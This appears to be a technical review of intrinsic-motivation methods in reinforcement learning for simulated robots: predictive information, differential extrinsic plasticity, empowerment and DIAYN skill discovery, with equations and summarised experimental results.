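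They tested four network structures and discuss in detail the one with the clearest differences. Every positive weight on predictive information sped up that network's learning during the first 4,000 updates. By about 5,000 updates, the runs without an intrinsic reward had overtaken those with a 5% weight and roughly caught up with those at 2.5% and 3.75%. Only the runs at 1.25% stayed ahead, and the differences were not significant. Entropy worked better as an intrinsic reward, with every positive weight improving learning speed and overall performance.

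The second task was ordinary walking, using a simulated hexapod with 12 motorised joints. Its reward was the distance between its starting point and its position after 1,000 steps. Its controller was a rhythm-generating network, a type already known to work for walking. The algorithm learned the weights for one leg and copied them to the other five, so it had only 32 parameters to learn. Across 100 runs per setting, neither predictive information nor entropy had any noticeable effect, and the robot learned to walk within 250 updates regardless.

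For the third task, Zahedi and colleagues put a different hexapod in a walled trap. It earned nothing inside the trap, and outside it earned its distance from the trap's edge after 25 seconds. The controller was a generic one-layer network with 156 parameters and no built-in rhythm. The walls were up to 0.2 metres high, compared with 0.45 metres for the robot's lower leg. There were 30 runs per setting, and the researchers counted the updates needed before the robot reliably ended up 5 metres outside:

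| Wall height | Updates without intrinsic reward | Updates with a 1% weight on predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 500 | about 250 |
| 0.1 m | about 1,100 | about 350 |
| 0.2 m | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |

The benefit grew from a factor of two to a factor of five as escape became harder. But after long training, the robots with an intrinsic reward performed the same as the others or worse. Entropy gave much the same results as predictive information, so the experiment provides little reason to think that predictability caused the benefit.

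### Why the early gain did not last

If the intrinsic reward is added to the task reward with a constant weight, it continues to reward variety after the robot has found a good solution. At the maximum of the combined reward, any small policy change that improves the task reward lowers the weighted intrinsic reward by the same amount. Unless both rewards peak at the same policy, the robot therefore learns a policy that is slightly worse at the task than the best one. This hardly matters early in training, when most policies earn no task reward anyway.

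On the cart-pole task, entropy alone did better than predictive information. Zahedi and colleagues point out that the cart and pole are simple and deterministic, so the next angle is already easy to predict from the current one. Learning can do little to reduce the remaining uncertainty. They speculate that subtracting this uncertainty merely dampens the exploration that entropy encourages. This seems plausible, particularly since *R*<sub>in</sub> used only the angle and not the speed. An agent learning to swing the pole up has to try many speeds, and when the pole passes through the same angle at different speeds, its next angle is harder to predict from the current one. Predictive information did about as well as entropy on the trapped hexapod, which was less predictable.

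They had deliberately kept the weight constant because a drive that fades is at odds with open-ended learning. After these results, they recommended letting the weight decay. They also proposed multiplying the rewards or combining them in some other non-linear way, replacing random exploration with the gradient of predictive information, and trying other measures, especially causal ones.

### Multiplying the two rewards

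Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, tried multiplication on a simulated ant-like hexapod called Svenja. It has 24 controllable degrees of freedom, and the legs on each side differ in length, weight and strength. The reward at each step was based on

$$r_t=r_{\text{task},t}^{\,\xi}\;r_{\text{MI},t}^{\,1-\xi}$$

where *r*<sub>task</sub> is forward speed, *r*<sub>MI</sub> is the one-step predictive information averaged over individual sensors, and ξ sets the balance between them. At ξ = 1 only speed counts. The policy was random rather than deterministic and had about 2,800 parameters. Instead of waiting for the end of an episode, the algorithm estimated how to improve the policy every 10 simulated seconds while the robot kept moving.

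For each of five values of ξ, Montúfar and colleagues did 30 training runs of about 83 simulated hours each. Training with ξ = 0.75 produced the fastest walking, measured by the best run, the mean or the median. When speed was the only reward, some runs quickly found good gaits, but more than half made no significant progress, and performance sometimes dropped sharply. Runs at ξ = 0.5 improved later and were still improving when training stopped, while those at 0.25 and 0 never produced fast walking.

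Their explanation is that multiplication smooths the optimisation landscape. If each possible policy is a point on a map and its reward is the height, learning by small improvements can get stuck on a minor hill. Predictive information is low on many of these hills, so multiplying by it flattens them. A good gait has both high reward and high predictive information, so it remains a peak. They support this with a correlation of 0.79 between speed and predictive information. But that figure pools all the runs, including those trained to raise both quantities, and they did not measure the landscape.

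Multiplication does not remove the compromise built into a sum either. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln r_t=\xi\ln r_{\text{task},t}+(1-\xi)\ln r_{\text{MI},t}$$

which is again a weighted sum. The best gait for the task survives only if it also has high predictive information. A product is also zero whenever the task reward is zero, so inside the walled trap it would have given the robot nothing to learn from, and that is where the sum had helped most.

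Multiplication therefore probably doesn't explain why this experiment succeeded. In supplementary runs, Montúfar and colleagues used a plain weighted sum and got similar results. The more important difference from the 2013 walking task is probably that this task was harder. Svenja had far more parameters to learn and no built-in rhythm, so learning from speed alone often got stuck. Training also stopped after a fixed time, so the runs without an intrinsic reward might eventually have caught up.

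Results from artificial evolution are mixed. Zahedi and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev, in which a snake-like robot moved more robustly when its fitness score included predictive information. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, found no such benefit. They evolved small digital brains and multiplied each brain's task fitness by a bonus for one of eight measures,

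$$\omega=1.1^{\,\text{performance}}\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}}\right)$$

where κ is the value of the measure. A maximal κ doubles the fitness, which is worth about seven more correct answers.

Schossau and colleagues combined various measures with the task reward in two tasks, running 128 evolutions of 10,000 generations for each measure. In one task, the agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones over 80 trials. In the other, it had to produce a random-looking string of bits without any source of randomness. Several measures helped, including genome length and the amount of information the brain integrates. But two versions of predictive information, one between successive sensor readings and one between a reading and the next action, reduced the number of perfect performers in both tasks.

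Schossau and colleagues suggest that predictive information favours agents that react directly to what they sense, whereas both of their tasks require memory. An agent that has to remember where a block was should not choose its next move from its current sensor reading alone. In the random-number task, the agent's output also never affects its only sensor, so there are no bodily regularities to discover. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against predictive information as a general aid to learning than against its use for walking.

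### Differential extrinsic plasticity

The proposal to use a self-organising drive for exploration led to a different rule. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, call it differential extrinsic plasticity, or DEP. The controller is the same single layer of neurons as in the 2013 humanoid, with a matrix *C* of connections from sensors to motors. Each connection changes according to

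$$\tau\,\dot C_{ij}=(M\dot s')_i\,\dot s_j-C_{ij}$$

A dot means a rate of change, so *ṡ*<sub>j</sub> is how fast sensor *j* was changing, and *ṡ′* is how fast all the sensors are changing a moment later. The matrix *M* is a simple inverse model, which translates those later changes into the motor commands that could have caused them. The last term makes old connections fade over a time set by τ.

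If a robot's hip moves and the shoulder follows because the trunk links them, the connection from the hip sensor to the shoulder motor grows, and the next hip movement actively drives the shoulder. Der and Martius summarise the rule as "chaining together what changes together". An ordinary Hebbian rule would use the robot's own motor command in place of *Mṡ′* and so would largely leave out how the body and the ground responded.

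After each update, the algorithm rescales *C* to a fixed overall strength κ. If κ is too small, the robot comes to rest, and if it is too large, the movement becomes chaotic. At intermediate values, a rhythm can sustain itself. Over a full cycle of a simple oscillation, the average product of later and earlier velocities is proportional to a rotation matrix that moves the joints from their current phase to the next. A controller built from that product therefore commands the next phase of the same oscillation.

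DEP does not maximise any measure of information, and Der and Martius argue that exploration needs no separate drive such as curiosity. But they name the rules based on homeokinesis and predictive information as DEP's forerunners. The 2013 rule contains a similar product, but it uses deviations from a prediction where DEP uses the movements themselves, and it requires a matrix inversion.

A simulated humanoid with 18 motors started with all connections at zero and was dropped onto the floor. The impact set off small movements, which grew into swaying and eventually into crawling. When its hands were attached to the cranks of a wheel, the humanoid began to turn it, provided the wheel was heavy enough to resist its movements. A hexapod mostly swayed or jumped on the spot until Der and Martius added delayed sensor signals and wrote desired relations between the legs into *M* by hand. It then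 produced several insect-like gaits. They could save the connections for each gait and replay them in sequence, but the gaits depended a good deal on the relations they had written into *M*.

### DEP as exploration for muscle-driven bodies

Der and Martius argued that their rule might scale from 18 motors to the hundreds of muscles in a human body. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, put it to work on simulated bodies with up to 120. Such bodies have many more muscles than joints, and this defeats ordinary exploration noise. If *n* muscles share a joint and each contributes 1/*n* of the maximum force, independent noise of variance σ² in each gives a total force with variance

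$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 300 muscles, the typical random force on the joint is only about one seventeenth of what a single full-strength muscle would produce with the same noise. Muscles also respond slowly, so brief random twitches have little effect. To explore usefully, the agent has to activate groups of muscles together for long enough to move the limb.

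DEP can find such groups because muscles that act on the same joint change length together. As prior knowledge, Schumacher and colleagues supplied only which sensor belongs to which muscle and the fact that an excited muscle shortens. The sensor signal combines each muscle's length and force. *Lambda-Hold Control (2026)* likens the result to the stretch reflex, because the rule excites muscles that have lengthened and relaxes those that have shortened.

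Adding DEP's commands to those of the learned policy produced chaotic movement, so Schumacher and colleagues let the two take turns. After each action by the policy, there is a small chance that DEP takes over for a fixed number of steps. DEP also controls the body alone for an initial period, to fill the memory of experiences from which the policy learns. Because the reward never changes, DEP affects which experiences the agent has but not which policy is best. This avoids the compromise that a weighted sum imposes.

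The main learning algorithm was maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). For reaching tasks, Schumacher and colleagues also combined it with hindsight experience replay (HER), which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the limb ended up. The table gives success rates for the three reaching tasks and total rewards for the others, averaged over training:

| Task | Muscles | MPO | DEP + MPO | HER + MPO | DEP + HER + MPO |
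|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, two-joint arm | 6 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Reaching, human arm | 50 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Reaching, ostrich neck | 52 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Human hopping | 18 | 0 | 472 | – | – |
| Human running | 18 | 1,395 | 1,601 | – | – |
| Ostrich running | 120 | 4,064 | 4,432 | – | – |

DEP helped most where rewards were rare. In the hopping task, the agent earned a reward only while its centre of mass was above 1.08 metres, and MPO alone never earned any. When Schumacher and colleagues split the two-joint arm's inputs into as many as 600, MPO's performance fell steeply without DEP but hardly changed with it. DEP added little for the ostrich neck, where HER had already solved most of the problem.

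The running results resemble those of 2013 in that the ostrich with DEP learned faster at first, but its average performance dropped late in training and ended level with MPO. Its best saved policy still reached the highest top speed recorded for that model. In human running, all five training runs with DEP found a symmetrical, alternating gait, compared with one of five without it. The policies trained with DEP also coped better with steps and slopes that were not in their training.

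These gaits were effective but unnatural, with joints bent too far and opposing muscles pulling against each other. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2023) therefore kept DEP-RL and added penalties for muscle effort and pain. Learning collapsed when the effort penalty was strong from the start, so the algorithm raises the penalty's weight only while the agent is walking well and lowers it when performance falls. On uneven ground, the simplest of the four human models walked 10.42 metres on average, against 2.46 metres for a reflex-based controller.

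The same method could address the problem of the constant weight, even though effort is a penalty rather than a drive to explore. A designer could lower the weight on an intrinsic reward while the agent does well at its task and raise it again if the task changes. A weight that only decays over time could not rise again.

### Comparisons from 2026

DEP-RL remains competitive on much larger bodies. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate policies for 22 tasks on a human body with 416 muscles. DEP-RL succeeded in 48% of test episodes on average, compared with 13% for SAC and 3% for PPO, two standard algorithms. DynSyn-SAC, which groups muscles that tend to act together, had the highest average, at 52%. It did much better than DEP-RL in locomotion (81% against 41%) but worse in tasks such as climbing stairs and catching (31% against 51%). DEP-RL had some success on every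 task, while DynSyn-SAC had none on six. Ou and colleagues caution that the scores do not establish a statistically reliable ranking.

Wei, Zuo and Sui (2026), in *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow*, introduce QFLEX, a newer alternative to DEP-RL. It starts from a random action and shifts it in the direction that increases the agent's learned estimate of future reward. QFLEX learned faster than DEP-RL on the muscle-driven benchmarks they tried, including ostrich running. It also taught a body with 700 muscles to run and to imitate a ballet routine. However, QFLEX relies on the task reward to direct its exploration, and the benchmarks did not include the hopping task, in which an agent exploring without DEP never earned any reward.

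## Empowerment in grid worlds, pendulums and groups

Empowerment scores the situation a robot is in by how much the robot could do from there, whereas predictive information scores the movements it makes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They had noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and that players of the board game Othello do better when they keep many moves available. They wanted one measure that could cover all these cases.

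### Actions as messages

An agent has no control if all its actions have the same result, however many actions it has. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measure control by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions into the channel and receives a sensor reading a few steps later. The more one can infer from the reading about which sequence the agent chose, the more control the agent has.

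A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can carry, whatever the sender's habits. For the left-right sensor that was correct 90% of the time, the capacity is the 0.53 bits it carries when the agent chooses both directions equally often. The *n*-step empowerment of a state *w* is the capacity of the channel from *n* successive actions to the sensor reading that follows them:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(w)=\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}\,|\,w)$$

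The maximum is over all probability distributions over the action sequences. The agent never has to carry those sequences out, so the measure describes what it could do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls this potential empowerment, to distinguish it from the control an agent has through a particular set of skills. To choose actions using empowerment, an agent usually predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

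Only effects the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never notices any consequence, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

When nothing is random, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin and colleagues, also 2005) places an agent on an unbounded grid. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. Two steps allow 25 action sequences but only 13 final cells, so the two-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or about 3.70 bits.

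In the corner of a large walled room, the same agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. From the next cell along either wall it can reach 8, so it moves there. It then moves away from the wall to a cell from which it can reach 11, and two more moves raise the number to 12 and then 13. After that it has no preference, because empowerment is the same in every cell at least two steps from all the walls.

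Noise lowers the value. Suppose each action takes the agent to the intended cell only 80% of the time, and otherwise to one of the other four cells at random. Without noise, the one-step empowerment in open space is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits. With noise it is

$$\log_2 5-\left(-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.05\right)\approx 1.20\text{ bits}$$

which is worth about as much as 2.3 perfectly reliable choices. The agent can still end up in any of the five cells, but it has less say over which.

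### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes no longer works once there is noise, and the best distribution over action sequences is rarely obvious. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, finds it by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence *a*, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current probabilities:
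$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$$
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2<sup>*d*(*a*)</sup>, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of *d* hardly changes. That average is the capacity.

In the open grid, each of the 25 two-step sequences starts with probability 1/25. Five of them end where they began, because the agent can stay put twice or go out and back in any of four directions. Since these five share an outcome, their *d* is only log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits. The four sequences that move twice in the same direction are each the only way to reach their cell, so their *d* is 4.64 bits. The other 16 each share a final cell with one other sequence and have a *d* of 3.64 bits. The average *d* is 3.54 bits. One update makes all 13 cells equally likely and raises the average to its maximum of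 3.70 bits, though noisy worlds generally need more updates.

The adjustment matters most when many action sequences end in the same state. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with a world of three states, one of which is a dead end. In one of the other states, the agent's two actions have different results, but most longer sequences finish in the dead end. If the agent chose all sequences equally often, its effective number of outcomes would fall from 2 after one step to 1.14 after five. Its empowerment stays at the equivalent of 2 outcomes because the algorithm shifts the probability onto the sequences that still lead to different states.

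### Why an upright pole is an empowered state

Jung and colleagues applied the measure to bodies that move continuously. In a simulation without noise, any two torques lead to slightly different angles, so every state would have the maximum score. To avoid this, they added Gaussian noise to the predicted outcomes, which has the same effect as limited sensor resolution. They estimated the averages in the algorithm from 200 random samples per action sequence.

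Their simplest test was a one-metre pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor could exert at most 5 newton metres, about half the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal, so it had to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy. The agent chose from five torques and looked three decisions (0.6 seconds) ahead, which gave 125 possible sequences. By always moving towards higher empowerment, it swung the pole up from hanging and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run. Dynamic programming, a standard way of computing optimal behaviour, produced nearly the same movement when given an explicit reward for reaching the top.

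The reason lies in the equation of motion,

$$\ddot\varphi=\frac{mgl\sin\varphi-\mu\dot\varphi+u}{ml^2}$$

where φ is the angle from upright, *u* is the motor's torque, *m* and *l* are the pole's mass and length, *g* is gravity and μ is friction. Near the top, gravity pushes the pole further in whichever direction it already leans, so it magnifies the effect of a small torque. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pole back. If friction is ignored, an extra newton metre applied for 0.6 seconds changes the final angle by about 0.24 radians near the top but 0.13 near the bottom. It changes the final speed by 1.02 radians per second near the top and 0.30 near the bottom. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in both quantities, so the agent can tell more of its 125 sequences apart when the pole is upright.

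The empowerment agent can hold an unstable posture, which Martius and colleagues thought their predictive-information rule might be unable to do. That rule also favours sensitivity, but it keeps destabilising whatever the robot is doing, whereas the empowerment agent stays at the most sensitive point it can find. Staying there is a drawback for open-ended learning, because the agent has nothing left to seek once the pole is upright.

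Jung and colleagues also simulated a bicycle that moves at constant speed and falls if it leans more than 12 degrees. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of the failures were physically unavoidable. The agent avoids falling because no action has any effect after a fall, so empowerment is zero. This is partly due to how the simulation treats a fall, since a real robot lying on the floor can still move its limbs, and its empowerment would drop but not to zero.

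The hardest test was the acrobot, two linked poles with a motor only at the joint between them, like a gymnast on a bar who can bend only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and balanced it there. Full torque in either direction was too crude for balancing, so Jung and colleagues gave the agent a third action, a controller they had designed for the handstand and which was useful only very close to that posture. Empowerment therefore accounts for the swing, but the balancing relied partly on knowledge of the task.

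They accept that the drive would not bring a pole to rest at an arbitrary angle, even if a user wanted that. Their examples are all survival problems, in which the natural goal is to avoid states where actions no longer affect what happens.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

The time and memory the exact method needs grow exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. With *k* actions and *n* steps there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> sequences, and both time and memory grow with the square of that number. Five actions make 125 sequences over three steps and almost 10 million over ten, and every further step multiplies the work by 25. Jung and colleagues lengthened their lookahead for the bicycle and the acrobot by holding each action for four simulation steps, which made control coarser.

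Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) used random samples instead in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. In a world without noise, the agent needs only the number of outcomes it can reach. If a random sequence leads to outcome *s* with probability *p*(*s*), then *m* random sequences will find roughly

$$|S|-\sum_{s}\big(1-p(s)\big)^m$$

of the |*S*| possible outcomes. A place that one sequence in a thousand reaches has a 63% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples. The estimate is therefore too low when some places are hard to reach, and it favours places with several routes to them.

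Their world resembled Minecraft. An agent could move in four directions, take or place a block in any of six directions, destroy the block it was carrying, or wait. These 12 actions allow about 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> sequences of 15 steps. At each turn the agent sampled 1,000 sequences for every action it might take and counted the different positions where they ended.

Salge and colleagues put three kinds of body into identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five layers. After 1,000 turns the results looked quite different:

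- An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase.
- A flying agent cleared away the blocks in the middle, since to it they were only obstacles.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

The climbing and flying agents each made a world that gave their own kind of body more empowerment than it gave the other kind. The third agent never dug down. Oddly, the positions it could have reached by digging still counted among its options, because the formula does not depend on whether an agent can come back.

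In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world and the agent started on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent, meaning its later moves had no effect. Nearly every agent soon picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program did not include a plan for building a bridge, but picking up the block and placing it over the lava each gave the agent more options at that moment.

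In a third experiment, lava spread across the floor. Most agents built a small island, some dug a cave and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. The starting conditions were identical, so the differences in their behavior came from the random samples.

These are the most varied results in the early work on empowerment, and the score has no term for bridges, stairs or shelters. But the agents had an exact model of the world, including how lava spreads, and the counting method does not work if outcomes are random. The agents also did not keep building for long. In a typical run, the climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, and then the agent stayed at the top of its staircase.

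### Empowerment from the sensitivity of the dynamics

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) avoid listing sequences altogether in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They first predict what the body would do if the agent did nothing. They then calculate how much a small push at each moment would change the final state. For a push at step *r* and a final state at step *T*, the chain rule of calculus gives

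$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial a_r}=J_{T-1}\cdots J_{r+2}\,J_{r+1}\,g_r$$

where *g*<sub>r</sub> is the immediate effect of the push and each *J* is a matrix that describes how a small deviation grows or shrinks over one step. Placed side by side, these effects form a sensitivity matrix *F*. For weak pushes, the change in the final state is then *F* times the list of pushes, plus noise. Engineers have long known the capacity of such a channel:

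$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\sigma_i=P}\ \frac12\sum_i\ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i)$$

Each ρ<sub>i</sub> comes from the singular values of *F* and measures how strongly the agent can influence the state in one independent direction. *P* is the total power available for the pushes, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the share allocated to direction *i*.

A procedure called water-filling finds the best way to divide the power among the directions. For two directions with strengths 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, it assigns 0.875 to the stronger direction and 0.125 to the weaker, which gives an empowerment of 0.81 nats. With half the power, it would assign all of it to the stronger direction. The empowerment formula closely resembles the score ½ ln(1 + *L*²) for the single neuron trained on predictive information, but ρ<sub>i</sub> amplifies the agent's own actions, whereas the slope *L* amplified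 noise.

This takes far less computation. In the pendulum test, Tiomkin and colleagues looked half a second ahead in steps of a millisecond. With only two torques to choose from, the exact method would compare 2<sup>500</sup> sequences, whereas *F* has two rows and 500 columns. With a motor limited to 1 newton metre, the agent brought the pole upright after about 13 seconds and held it there. It also balanced a pole on a moving cart. For a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, it balanced both links without a purpose-built balancing action like the one the acrobot had needed.

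With two related measures, the single pendulum swung upright even sooner, after about 10 seconds. One measures the effect of only the first action on the whole path that follows, and the other measures how fast the effects of a single push grow over time. The swing-up therefore depends on seeking states where small actions have large effects, not on the exact definition of empowerment.

The method is limited because it assumes weak control signals and smooth dynamics. The derivatives along an idle agent's path don't show that the agent could pick up a block and build a bridge.

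### Early neural estimates

Tiomkin and colleagues worked from known equations of motion. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende (2015) and Karl and colleagues (2017) had already trained neural networks to estimate empowerment when the dynamics were unknown. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) compares the two methods. Only Mohamed and Rezende's could work from images. Both had to estimate mutual information from samples, and a reliable estimate can require exponentially many samples.

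Zhao and colleagues trained networks to compress camera images and action sequences into short lists of numbers. They required the future list *z*<sub>t+k</sub> to be a matrix times the list *b*<sub>t</sub> for the actions,

$$z_{t+k}\approx A(z_t)\,b_t$$

where the matrix *A* depends on the current image. Water-filling can then compute the capacity directly. For the pendulum, pairs of images 64 pixels wide and high supplied the angle and speed. The map of empowerment looked much like one that earlier researchers had calculated from the true equations, and an agent trained on it as its only reward learned to swing the pole up and balance it.

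They also added empowerment to a reward for reaching a goal through one of two tunnels. Empowerment was low inside a tunnel, where the agent kept bumping into the walls. Adding it could change the agent's choice between a short, narrow tunnel and a longer but safer route.

### Two pendulums and a flock

When several agents share a world, each one's actions disturb the others. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend the sensitivity method to this case in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. For each agent, the algorithm treats the influence of the others' actions as extra noise and uses water-filling to find the best distribution of that agent's power. It repeats this for each agent in turn until none could gain by changing its distribution alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

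The first system had two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled the torque at its own hinge and sensed its own angle. When both agents acted to increase their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one usually stood upright and held the other down through the tendon. Agents of similar strength could both reach the top, although each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. If the right-hand agent instead acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum could reach the top with motors too weak to get it there otherwise.

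The second system was a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. Each agent sensed its own heading and could steer, but it also tended to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. Without the empowerment drive, the flock soon moved in a single direction and the average empowerment fell. When every agent sought its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

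A likely explanation is that aligned neighbours pull an agent back whenever it turns, as gravity pulls back a hanging pole. Where neighbours move both ways, their pulls partly cancel and the agent has more control over its heading. In another run, 99 of 100 agents sought to raise the empowerment of a chosen leader. These 99 aligned with one another, and the leader moved against them.

In the experiments, one rule produced dominance, cooperation or division, depending on the agents' strength and whose empowerment they sought. The experiments are only suggestive as models of animal groups, because Shah and colleagues did not compare them with recorded flocks. The computation for each round grows with the square of the number of agents, but distant agents in the flock had almost no influence on one another, so an algorithm could ignore most pairs.

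### The choice of sensors and horizon

Empowerment has no term for a task, but it depends on what the designer lets the agent sense. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by adding a box to their open grid. Without the box, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. If it cannot sense the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, and the agent has no reason to approach the box.

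The flock depends on its sensors in a similar way. Shah and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximised the number of different views they could bring about. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. The two models also differ in other ways, but sensing a view instead of a heading probably explains much of the contrast.

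One reply is that an agent cannot use control it cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues also argue that evolution would fit an animal's sensors to what its actions can affect. An animal in total darkness would lose its eyes, unless it could produce a flash of light. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) proposed empowerment as a guide to the direction of such evolution. According to Salge and colleagues, when each sensor carried a penalty, some sensors reliably disappeared and others provided enough empowerment to be kept.

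This answer is reasonable for animals, but an engineer chooses a robot's sensors, and that choice can come close to specifying a task. The block-world agents scored only their own position, so they unsurprisingly built things that helped them move around.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. It was higher at the cell where a passenger was waiting and up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger opened new possibilities. Farther away, the passenger made no difference. The researchers chose the horizon, step length and noise level for each system by trial and error. Too little noise makes every action seem distinct, while too much makes them all seem alike.

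Newer definitions reduce the problem but do not remove it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, but a discount factor still sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores the whole path instead of its last point, and lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. The 2005 definition fixes the entire action sequence in advance, so it ignores an agent's ability to correct mistakes along the way.

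### The need for a model

To calculate empowerment, an agent must know what would follow from actions it has not taken. Salge and colleagues gave their agents this knowledge, and they point out that a learned model could be wrong about places the agent has hardly explored. The model may predict that outcomes there are random, and the agent would then stay away, although exploring might have shown that it could control them.

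Jung and colleagues had already tested the pendulum agent while it learned its model as it acted. It reached steady performance after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm given an explicit reward for balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely its grid divided the possible states, though it eventually performed somewhat better. The comparison unfairly favours empowerment, because the empowerment agent's model could generalise from a few observations to similar states, while RMAX had to visit each grid cell separately and also learn the reward.

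To encourage exploration, Jung and colleagues also raised the estimated empowerment towards its maximum possible value where the agent's model was uncertain, which made unfamiliar actions attractive. This answers the practical objection for a small system, but the incentive to learn about the world came from this bonus and not from empowerment itself.

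## Skill discovery on four-legged robots

Skill discovery doesn't require predicting the outcomes of untried actions, as empowerment does. The agent carries out a limited set of behaviours, and the algorithm checks whether they lead to different states. One policy, π(*a*|*s*,*z*), controls the robot, and its extra input *z* is a code that the algorithm picks at random at the start of each episode. The policy's behaviour under each code is a skill, and the algorithm scores the skills by the mutual information between codes and states.

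Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, usually called DIAYN, in *Diversity is All You Need*. They point out that the score can be read as the empowerment of an agent whose available actions are its skills. But DIAYN gives every code the same chance of being chosen and learns what each code should do, whereas empowerment searches for the best probabilities.

### A reward for recognisable behaviour

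The mutual information between states and codes is

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z|S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z|s)-\ln p(z)\big]$$

Here *p*(*z*) is the fixed probability of choosing code *z*, and *p*(*z*|*s*) is the probability that *z* was running if the robot is in state *s*. Calculating *p*(*z*|*s*) exactly would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN instead trains a discriminator, a network that looks at a state and outputs its own estimate *q*(*z*|*s*). Putting the estimate in place of the true probability changes the result by

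$$I(S;Z)-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z|s)-\ln p(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|s)}{q(z|s)}\right]\ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the estimate, which is never negative. The version with *q* is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal when the discriminator is exactly right. Training the discriminator tightens the bound, while training the policy raises it. The policy's reward at each step is the quantity inside the average:

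$$r=\ln q(z|s)-\ln p(z)$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely skills and the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct one. The reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.125 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If it assigns a probability of 1 to the correct skill, the reward reaches its maximum of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. If it assigns the same probability to all eight skills, the reward is 0.

Subtracting ln *p*(*z*) only adds a constant when all codes are equally likely, but it affects behaviour if the robot can end an episode early. Without the constant, the reward in the example would be −0.69, and no state could have a reward above 0. The best policy would then be to end the episode by falling over as soon as possible. With the constant, the reward is positive in any state where the discriminator identifies the code better than chance, so continuing the episode in such states increases the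 total reward.

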